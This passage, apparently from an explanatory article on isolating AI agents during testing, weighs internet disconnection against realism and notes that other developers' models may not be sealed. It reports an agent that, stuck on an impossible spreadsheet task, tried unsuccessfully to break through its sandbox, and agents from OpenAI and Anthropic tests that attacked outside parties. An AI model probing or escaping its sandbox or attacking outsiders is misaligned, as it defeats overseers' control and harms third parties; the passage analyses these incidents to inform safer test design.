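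Disconnecting an agent can also give it a reason to try to break out. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent a spreadsheet task it couldn't complete, because the task depended on internet files the agent couldn't reach. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried, unsuccessfully, to break through the boundary. Cutting more connections without changing the tasks would put more agents in this position. Siren's results suggest telling agents what they may not do and giving them a permitted way to report that they are stuck.

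The case for complete disconnection is strongest for tests of dangerous skills with the usual safeguards switched off. These tests are the most dangerous, and disconnecting the model loses the least because nobody is waiting for its work. Disconnection does make the tests somewhat less realistic. Anthropic wants a wider discussion of how to weigh the added realism of internet access against the risks, and according to The Next Web, it now requires outside partners to meet conditions before they run unreleased models without safeguards.

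Even perfect isolation would contain only the systems whose developers use it. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to match the capabilities of its agents soon, and attackers to use groups of such agents deliberately. A developer that disconnects its own models accepts the drawbacks, while a rival or a criminal who doesn't can still put everyone at risk. This is a serious objection to isolation as a complete plan, but a poor reason for a developer to leave its own tests open. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents attacked outsiders from tests that those companies had commissioned and could have sealed better. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI sealed its tests, so it needed defences that would work when somebody else's isolation failed.
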